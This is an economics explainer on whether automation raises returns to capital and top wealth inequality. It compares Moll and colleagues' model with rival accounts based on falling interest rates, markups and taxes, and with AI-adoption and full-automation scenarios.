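Taxing automation until firms stop using it is a blunter policy. The simulations in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* show that its cost depends almost entirely on the effects of automation itself.

| Effect of taxing automation down to zero | Total consumption | Capital |
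|---|---|---|
| If automation strongly raises productivity | −15% | −39% |
| If automation mostly displaces workers and makes old equipment obsolete | +105% | +25% |

These scenarios use chosen assumptions and are not estimates for a real economy. The second deliberately combines several harmful effects, including workers losing skills.

Even in the favorable scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation, although total consumption is 18% higher. A tax that ended automation would protect these households but raise no revenue, because there would be nothing left to tax. A smaller tax leaves some automation in place and raises money to distribute. In the unfavorable scenario, giving that money to people with low earnings and few assets, instead of paying everyone the same amount, more than doubles what the poorest low-skilled households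 receive.

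## Whether higher returns explain rising inequality at the top

If automation has made the rich richer through higher returns, American data should show that the return to wealth has risen since about 1980 and that income from wealth accounts for much of the growth in top incomes. The best-known fact about returns in this period, the fall in interest rates, seems to contradict the argument.

### Measured returns

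Moll and colleagues agree that the safe interest rate fell, and they attribute most of the decline to demographic change, high saving abroad and slower productivity growth. But large fortunes consist mainly of businesses, so Moll and colleagues also measured the return on business capital. They took the income left after wages, taxes and depreciation, divided it by the cost of replacing the capital, and added expected gains in the capital's price. They calculated this return in three ways, for different parts of American business, and it rose in all three.

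| Measure | Period | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interest rate | 1960–2020 | −3 |
| Return on business capital | 1970–2020 | +1 to +2 |
| Return to top investors' wealth | since 1980 | +0.5 to +2 |
| Return gap | since 1980 | +1.5 to +3.5 |

Borrowing helps explain why investors' returns rose while the safe rate fell, because their debt became cheaper. Estimates of what investors owe, including through the firms they own, range from nothing to 50 cents for every dollar of their own money, depending on the data source and whether government bonds count as part of the portfolio.

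The return gap rose by more than the return itself because economic growth slowed. Trend growth has fallen by about 1.2 points since 1980, and with σ = 2 the formula for the gap doubles this decline, adding 2.4 points. (The published figures don't quite fit together, since the last two rows of the table differ by only 1 to 1.5 points.) Slow growth can count as evidence for higher returns because, in the model, slower growth by itself lowers all returns by about the same 2.4 points and leaves the gap unchanged. Business returns should therefore have fallen a good deal, but they rose. If σ is 1, the expected fall is only half as large, so the rise is less puzzling.

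The estimates leave out housing and mortgages, so they describe business owners better than families whose main asset is a home. They also don't account for changes in ρ, the rate at which households discount the future. Moll and colleagues argue that ρ has probably fallen, which would mean the true gap rose even more, but they don't measure this.

### Low interest rates as a rival explanation

A more serious problem is that the return on what capital costs to build can differ from the return on what it costs to buy. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and earns $8 million a year, and nobody can easily build another. Its return at replacement cost is 8%. If investors become willing to accept 5%, the factory will sell for $160 million. Its return at replacement cost is still 8%, but a new buyer earns only 5%, and the old owner is $60 million richer.

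Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues (2021), in *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates*, found that expected returns fell on American stocks and housing as well as on bonds. Moll and colleagues found that the returns shareholders actually received stayed level or rose, but those returns include the one-time price gains that falling rates produce. Both findings can be true, because people who already owned businesses did well while people who bought shares later could expect lower returns.

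Falling interest rates can therefore make wealth more unequal without any automation. When rates fall, assets that pay off far in the future rise most in value. A one-percentage-point fall adds roughly 30% to the price of an asset whose average payment is 30 years away, compared with 5% if it is five years away. Rich households hold more of their wealth in shares and private businesses, which pay off late, while poorer households hold more of theirs in deposits, cars and houses. Greenwald and colleagues calculate that falling rates explain 95% of the rise in the top 10%'s share of financial wealth between 1983 and 2019, but only 57% of the rise in the top 1%'s share.

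Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant (2024), in *Wealth Inequality in a Low Rate Environment*, explain more of what happened at the very top. Founders sell shares to pay for their companies' growth, and when investors accept lower returns, those shares sell for more. A founder who needs $10 million must sell 20% of a company worth $50 million but only 10% of one worth $100 million. After three such rounds, the founder owns 51% in the first case and 73% in the second. People who live off a portfolio lose from low rates, so the overall effect depends on who reaches the top.

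Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant traced the fortunes of the 100 richest Americans and found that, over the years, their firms had raised more money from shareholders than they had paid out. Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in the return investors require raises the tail index of wealth by about 4%. Required returns fell by about two points between 1985 and 2015, while the index rose by about 22%, so the fall explains roughly 40% of the increase.

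Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant cite "Uneven Growth" as part of the research on how much top investors earn. The two papers' percentages can't be added together because their explanations overlap: cheap finance helps business owners in both. They differ on the return on American business capital, which Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant treat as constant. If they are right, the fall in rates can explain most of what Moll and colleagues attribute to automation. The model in "Uneven Growth" cannot explain the fall in the safe rate, which rises slightly in its simulation of automation, so something else must have lowered it in any case.

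It also matters whether the rich can spend their gains. Moll wrote *Asset-Price Redistribution* (2025) with five co-authors, including Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant. As Greenwald and colleagues describe an earlier version, it measures how falling rates affect a household by the assets it later buys or sells, and applies this to Norway, where most wealth is housing. When house prices double, a retiree who sells gains, a first-time buyer loses, and a family that stays in its house is no better off. Greenwald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the United States, estimating that people born in the 2000s lose more than 8% of their lifetime consumption because of the decline in rates. In "Uneven Growth", by contrast, asset prices don't change, and the higher return is extra income that owners can spend every year.

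### Income from wealth or pay for work

The capital-returns channel also requires that top incomes grew because of capital. Moll and colleagues checked this for 1980–2012 with two data sets. The first consists of tax records, which are reliable for the very rich but miss income that people don't have to report, such as profits that a company keeps and reinvests. The second is the distributional national accounts of Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who add this missing income so that the total matches national income. They have to estimate who received it, largely from the corporate income that people report on their tax returns.

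Two sets of estimates show incomes in the top 0.1% growing by about 5% a year while those in the bottom half stagnated. They differ on how much of the growth at the top came from capital, partly because they treat firms whose owners also work in them differently. Many of these firms are S-corporations, a type of American company whose profits go straight onto the owners' tax returns. If a dentist's practice makes a profit of $400,000 after paying the dentist a salary, Piketty, Saez and Zucman count the whole profit as capital income. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick argue that 75% of such profits, or $300,000 here, is pay for the owner's work, which the owner reports as profit to save tax.

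In the tax records, capital accounts for around 60% of income growth in the top 0.1% if S-corporation profits count as capital income, and about 30% if most of them count as pay. In the national accounts, capital accounts for around half of income growth in the top 1% and about two-thirds in the top 0.01%, and reclassifying S-corporation profits hardly changes these shares. Moll and colleagues put the range for the very top at 30% to 70%.

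The lower figure is probably too low. Capital makes up less than 10% of all income in the tax records, compared with 25–30% in the national accounts, and most of the missing income belongs to owners. The higher figure, 70%, depends on many estimates of who owns what, and it is still less than in the model, where capital provides almost all of the gain for the top 0.1%. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that pay at the top grew more than their model predicts and suggest that other kinds of technical change favored the best-paid workers.

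### Automation, markups and taxes

Suppose that returns did rise and did concentrate wealth. Automation might still not be the reason, because Moll and colleagues assume from the start that it caused the whole decline in the labor share. In their extended model, the top of the distribution depends on a broader measure of capital's share, which includes profits from market power and subtracts taxes:

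*after-tax capital share = (1 − tax rate) × (1 − labor's share of costs / markup)*

The markup is the price divided by the cost of production. If labor is 65.5% of costs and there are no markups or taxes, the share is 34.5%, as in 1980. Automation that cuts labor to 57.2% of costs raises the share to 42.8%. If firms instead charge 14.5% more than their costs, the share also rises to 42.8%, without any automation. Cutting the tax rate on capital from 35% to about 19% would raise the share by the same proportion.

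Taxes and market power could also explain higher returns. Moll and colleagues cite research that finds rising markups, and Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant mention work by Hubmer, Krusell and Smith in which less progressive taxes played a key role in raising after-tax returns. If automation caused only half of the fall in the labor share, it would explain about 35% of the observed increase in top inequality instead of 70%.

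Wages are a better way to tell these causes apart. Automation hurts routine workers most, while there is no obvious reason a general rise in markups would. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the groups that lost the most tasks had the worst wage growth. This is good evidence that automation happened on a large scale, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline in the labor share automation caused.

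Economists also dispute how far the labor share fell. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and markups. The housing part matters little here, because Moll and colleagues used figures for nonfinancial corporations. In a June 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas cited a paper which finds that the American labor share has not fallen at all if the accounting rules stay the same over time. If that is correct, most of the shock that drives the simulation disappears.

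Moll and colleagues report that top incomes tend to rise relative to other incomes when the capital share rises, both in a panel of countries and in Britain during the industrial revolution. This supports the link between the capital share and inequality, though it can't identify the cause either.

### The speed of the rise

The top 1%'s share of American income doubled between 1980 and 2012. In the model, thirty years of the higher return gap would make a fortune only about a fifth larger than it would otherwise be, and differences this small take generations to change the distribution.

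*The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016), by Xavier Gabaix, Jean-Michel Lasry, Pierre-Louis Lions and Moll, showed that standard models of random growth produce changes in top inequality that are far too slow. "Uneven Growth" uses a model of this kind and acknowledges that the criticism applies to it. This weakens the paper's headline result, because the figure of roughly 70% compares the model's long-run outcome with what had happened in the United States by 2007. The model would have produced much less in the 27 years to 2007.

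The 2016 paper also proposed letting some people earn persistently higher returns than others, or letting large fortunes earn more than small ones, as a remedy. Data on household wealth show such differences. Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant get faster changes by including founders whose companies grow very quickly, and a sudden rise in asset prices would produce even faster ones. Adding these features would make the model more realistic, but automation's share of the explanation might not stay at 70%.

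Moll and colleagues argue that even if extra saving by high earners holds the return down, top inequality depends on whether rich households accumulate wealth faster. These households could do so by saving more even if the return barely changed, although the return would then no longer be the main cause of rising inequality.

### Applying the model to AI

In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) adapted the model from "Uneven Growth" to AI in the United Kingdom. They used a survey of 28,588 workers that records their jobs and assets. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in jobs where AI can do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. High earners also own the most wealth and keep more of it in shares and other risky assets.

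They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 100, when one person has everything.

| Change in Gini coefficient, in points | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI, if it only replaces workers | −1.73 | +7.18 |

In Rockall and colleagues' simulation, AI reduces wage inequality because it displaces well-paid people, but wealth inequality rises about as much as it did with earlier automation. This is expected, because they assume that AI is adopted on a similar scale, and wealth at the top of the model depends mainly on capital's total share. The result shows what the capital-returns channel implies for AI, but it isn't independent evidence that the channel exists. If AI also makes high earners more productive, wage inequality falls less or not at all.

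In an extended version of the model, firms choose how much AI to use, and they use more of it because replacing expensive workers saves more. A 15% tax on capital then lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points after transfers. It also reduces output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%, nearly twice the losses from the same tax under earlier automation.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* calls "Uneven Growth" the closest analytic antecedent for its treatment of wealth. It simulates individual households whose returns differ persistently, as Gabaix and his co-authors recommended, and adds foreign ownership, which Moll and colleagues leave out. If a country imports its AI, the technology's owners collect about an eighth of its output as license fees in the main scenario, and foreigners eventually own around 70% of the country's capital. Wealth inequality among the country's own residents could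 then rise little while much of the gain from automation goes abroad. The simulation values shares at book value, so it omits the price gains that matter so much in the research on low interest rates.

### Wealth under full automation

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, makes a more extreme prediction without citing "Uneven Growth". They argue that accumulating capital used to limit its own effect on inequality, because machines became less useful when there were too few people to work with them. Once machines can do everything, that limit disappears, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. If some people also keep saving more or earning higher returns than others, their share of wealth keeps growing. Apart from taxes, the only thing left to slow this is that heirs sometimes squander their fortunes.

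These squandered fortunes closely resemble the dissipation shocks in "Uneven Growth". In that model, a household that loses everything starts again from its wages, but Trammell and Patel think it could never recover under full automation.

The formula in "Uneven Growth" points in the same direction if extended this far, although Moll and colleagues don't extend it that far themselves. If everyone earns the same wage, the richest 1% receive 7% of income when the net capital share is 43%, 25% when it is 70%, and 63% when it is 90%. As the capital share approaches 100%, their share of income also approaches 100%, even if shocks keep destroying fortunes at the same rate.

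Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that a rising capital share can settle at 60% or 70% rather than approach 100%. Unless labor becomes worthless, the share can approach 100% only if capital keeps accumulating forever. For that to happen, the return after depreciation must stay above what savers demand, which he puts at 3–5% a year, no matter how much capital there is. Scarce land or energy could push the return below that level. Rapid progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, so investors have to earn more to cover the loss in value.

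Dissipation shocks make this condition harder to meet. For wealth to grow without limit, households must accumulate it faster than shocks destroy it, which requires a return above ρ + pσ. With illustrative values of ρ = 4%, p = 4.5% and σ = 2, the return must exceed 13%. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, so they would probably not see this threshold as an obstacle, but their conclusion depends on that expectation.

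In the interview with Patel, Trammell argued that some rich people don't seem to tire of what capital can buy, so they would go on saving after others had stopped and might own most of the wealth in the long run. Imas answered that this depends on returns. He said that if people eventually have enough of what machines can make, returns will fall, and the rich will spend more and invest less.
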